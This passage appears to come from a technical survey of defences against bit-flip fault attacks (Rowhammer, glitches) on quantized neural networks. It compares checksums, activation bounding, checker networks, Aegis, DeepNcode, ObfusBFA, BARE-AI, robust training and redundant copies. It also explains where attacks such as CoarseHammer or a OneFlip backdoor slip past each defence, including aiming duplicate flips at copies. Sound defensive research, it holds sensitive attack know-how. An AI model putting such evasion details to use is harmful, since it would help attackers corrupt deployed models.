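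Even a keyed code protects only the data that the device checks, and only at the time of the check. A glitch can also skip the instruction that compares the codes. Wang and colleagues object that integrity checks need a trusted process that monitors the network continuously. The HASHTAG defence saves time by checking only the layers that a gradient search would attack. Velčický and colleagues cite a detection rate of 100% for it, but Abumandour and colleagues note that CoarseHammer does not use gradients to choose its targets.

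### Bounded activations and checker models

Limiting activations works well against the huge values that random flips cause in float32 networks. One such method, Ranger, records the largest value that each activation layer produces on a fifth of the training data, then cuts off anything above it. Abumandour and colleagues added Ranger to six int8 networks and repeated the CoarseHammer attack with the same flips, and the attack's success rate did not change on any of the networks.

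Ranger made no difference because int8 networks already limit their activations to nearly the same range. In 91% of the activation layers, Ranger's limits were exactly the ends of the int8 range, so the extreme values that a flipped bias produces fall within them. With stricter limits for each channel and operation, CoarseHammer's success rate fell from 89.8% to 66.5% on ResNet50 but stayed between 96.8% and 100% on the other five networks.

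DeepDyve runs a smaller checker network beside the main one. If the two disagree, the device runs the main network again. This works for a brief error in a calculation, because the second run will probably be correct. Rerunning the network cannot repair a flipped weight, which gives the same wrong answer each time.

Abumandour and colleagues tested DeepDyve with a checker half the size of the main network and flipped 20 bits in each. The defence flagged more than 96% of inputs after the attack, compared with 9% false alarms before it, but could not restore the correct answers. The agreement that DeepDyve aims for fell from 84% to 1%. The checker still worked as an alarm, and a device that reloaded its weights after a run of disagreements could have recovered.

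### Defences designed for attacks

Several defences try to make an attack more expensive or less predictable. The table lists four, with the costs and results from the papers.

| Defence | Cost | Reported effect | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | More than three times the memory for small networks | Output-specific attacks succeed 5 to 10 times less often | Random choices that the attacker cannot predict |
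| DeepNcode | 50% to 125% more memory for the weights | Attacks on 8-bit networks need up to 12.4 times as many flips | A decoding program that the attacker cannot alter |
| ObfusBFA | Extra operations in each run | Chosen flips land in random places | Secret random numbers |
| BARE-AI | Under 4% more chip area, under 3% more energy and about 10% more time | Detects up to 98% of attacks on vision networks and 74% to 95% on language models | Monitoring circuits that the attacker cannot reach |

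Aegis adds small classifiers to the inner layers of a network and lets each input exit at a randomly chosen one. Flips in the last layer have no effect on inputs that exit earlier. Wang and colleagues assumed the attacker knows everything about the defence except the random numbers, and also tested attacks adapted to it. With Aegis, one of the attacks needed 35 times as many flips. The added classifiers take extra memory, which is a heavy burden on a microcontroller. Yan and colleagues cite an accuracy loss of 1.2%.

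Aegis focuses on output-specific attacks partly because a defence against general failure can make output-specific attacks easier. Abumandour and colleagues report that storing each weight in a single bit raises the average number of flips that progressive bit search needs on ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. But when Wang and colleagues tested a backdoor attack, it needed 50 flips on a network with one-bit weights, compared with 206 on the ordinary version.

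DeepNcode stores each weight as a longer pattern of bits, chosen so that the patterns for different weights differ in many places. In an ordinary 4-bit format, one flip turns 5 (0101) into −3 (1101). With an example DeepNcode encoding from Velčický and colleagues, the same change takes seven flips. The attacker in their tests knows the network and can flip any of its stored bits, but cannot tamper with the program that decodes the weights.

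On a microcontroller, the program is in flash, so Rowhammer cannot alter the decoder, though a glitch might make the processor skip part of it. On a board that runs Linux, the decoder is in DRAM and is exposed to the kind of attack that Chen and colleagues carried out on compiled code. The codes also cover only 4-bit and 8-bit values, so int32 biases need separate protection.

ObfusBFA, published in 2025, inserts a random number of dummy operations to move vulnerable bits to different addresses. Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the method but not the random numbers, and they give the attacker a larger budget of flips. The defence depends on the claim that random flips are nearly harmless. To support this claim, they reversed each of 154,554 conditional jumps in a math library, one at a time. Only 85 of the reversals reduced accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts.

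Abumandour and colleagues argue that this claim does not hold for the small high-precision arrays, because a flip anywhere in them is enough for CoarseHammer, even if the addresses have shifted. They did not test the attack against ObfusBFA, so it is uncertain how well the defence would work.

*BARE-AI* (2026) describes circuits that record statistics about each layer's activations, such as the share of zeros. A small classifier on the chip uses these statistics to detect a damaged network, and a repair step moves abnormal weights back towards the layer's usual values. The tests included attacks adapted to the defence. Unlike ECC, the monitor has the same overhead however many bits the attacker flips. It must be built into the chip, so an engineer cannot add it to an existing board. It would probably miss a backdoor such as OneFlip until someone supplies the trigger.

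### Training with bit errors

Rakin and colleagues saw no benefit from training a network with a flipped bit in every batch, but Stutz, Chandramoorthy, Hein and Schiele (2021) had more success in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*. They limited the weights to a small range during training, which forces the network to rely on more of them. They also flipped bits as the network learned, using random flips in one version of the training and flips chosen by an attack in the other.

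The random version was meant for chips that save energy by running their memory at a low voltage, where bit errors are common, and the other version was meant to protect against attackers. When an attacker chose up to 320 bits to flip, an ordinary image classifier with ten classes was wrong more than 90% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The best protected network was wrong about 26% of the time.

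A network trained this way needs no extra memory or time on the device, but the manufacturer needs the training data and has to accept some loss of accuracy. A 26% error rate is still too high for many products, and a different search might find more damaging flips. Training therefore gives a checksum or other alarm more time to detect the attack, but does not replace the alarm.

### Guarding small arrays and reloading the weights

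Keeping three copies of every parameter and taking a majority vote would triple the model's memory, and few microcontrollers have room for that. Copying only the high-precision arrays takes far less memory. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues conclude that redundancy in the quantized U-Net could practically be limited to the biases. These take up about 28 kilobytes, so two extra copies would add 0.2% to the size of the unpruned 8-bit model.

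Abumandour built this protection into TensorFlow Lite Micro and measured it on a simulated low-power processor. It added 0.3% to the running time on average and at most 8.2% to the size of the model. He then flipped 32 random bits across all three copies of the arrays. Such attacks had reduced accuracy by at least a tenth in every run on DS-CNN and ResNet-8 without the protection, but succeeded in 0.4% of runs with it.

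The remaining failures fit the odds of two flips hitting the same bit in different copies. DS-CNN has about 18,800 bits in these arrays, and 32 flips form 496 pairs, so the chance of at least one match is about

496 × 2 / (3 × 18,800) ≈ 1.8%.

Only some of the matches involve a high bit, which would explain the lower figure of 0.4%. Radiation would practically never produce a match.

An attacker who knows about the copies can aim for the same bit in two of them. The second flip has to be exact, which removes CoarseHammer's main advantage, but the attack is still feasible on typical DDR4. Abumandour also acknowledges that the copies do not stop an attacker who knows the weights and flips bits in the int8 arrays. He proposes finding the most damaging of those bits before release and protecting them too. That would make the attack harder, though other damaging bits would remain.

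Reloading the weights protects all the arrays. The device periodically fetches a fresh copy from flash, verifies it with a keyed code or signature, and overwrites the copy in DRAM. At 50 megabytes per second, this takes about 0.6 seconds for the unpruned 8-bit U-Net and half a millisecond for its biases alone. With an hourly reload, a random error would last half an hour on average. An attacker using Rowhammer would have to flip the bits again after each reload, but could still do harm between reloads.

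The verification matters even if no attacker can write to flash. A program that reopens the model file may receive the copy cached in DRAM, which is the copy DeepHammer damages. The reload has to bypass the cached copy, or at least check it and read from flash if the check fails.

If the chip has enough internal SRAM, storing the small arrays in it protects them from Rowhammer. Lasers and radiation can still flip bits in SRAM, so the arrays also need a checksum or extra copies.

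The program also needs checks against glitches. Running the network twice and comparing the answers catches most brief errors, whether a particle or an attacker caused them, but doubles the computing time. Velčický and colleagues note that two precise faults defeat this kind of duplication in encryption software. A faster check counts how many filters each layer has processed and repeats the layer if the count is too low. It adds a few instructions per layer and would catch the skipped branch that Gaine and colleagues used to reduce their network to guessing, unless the attacker also skips the check.
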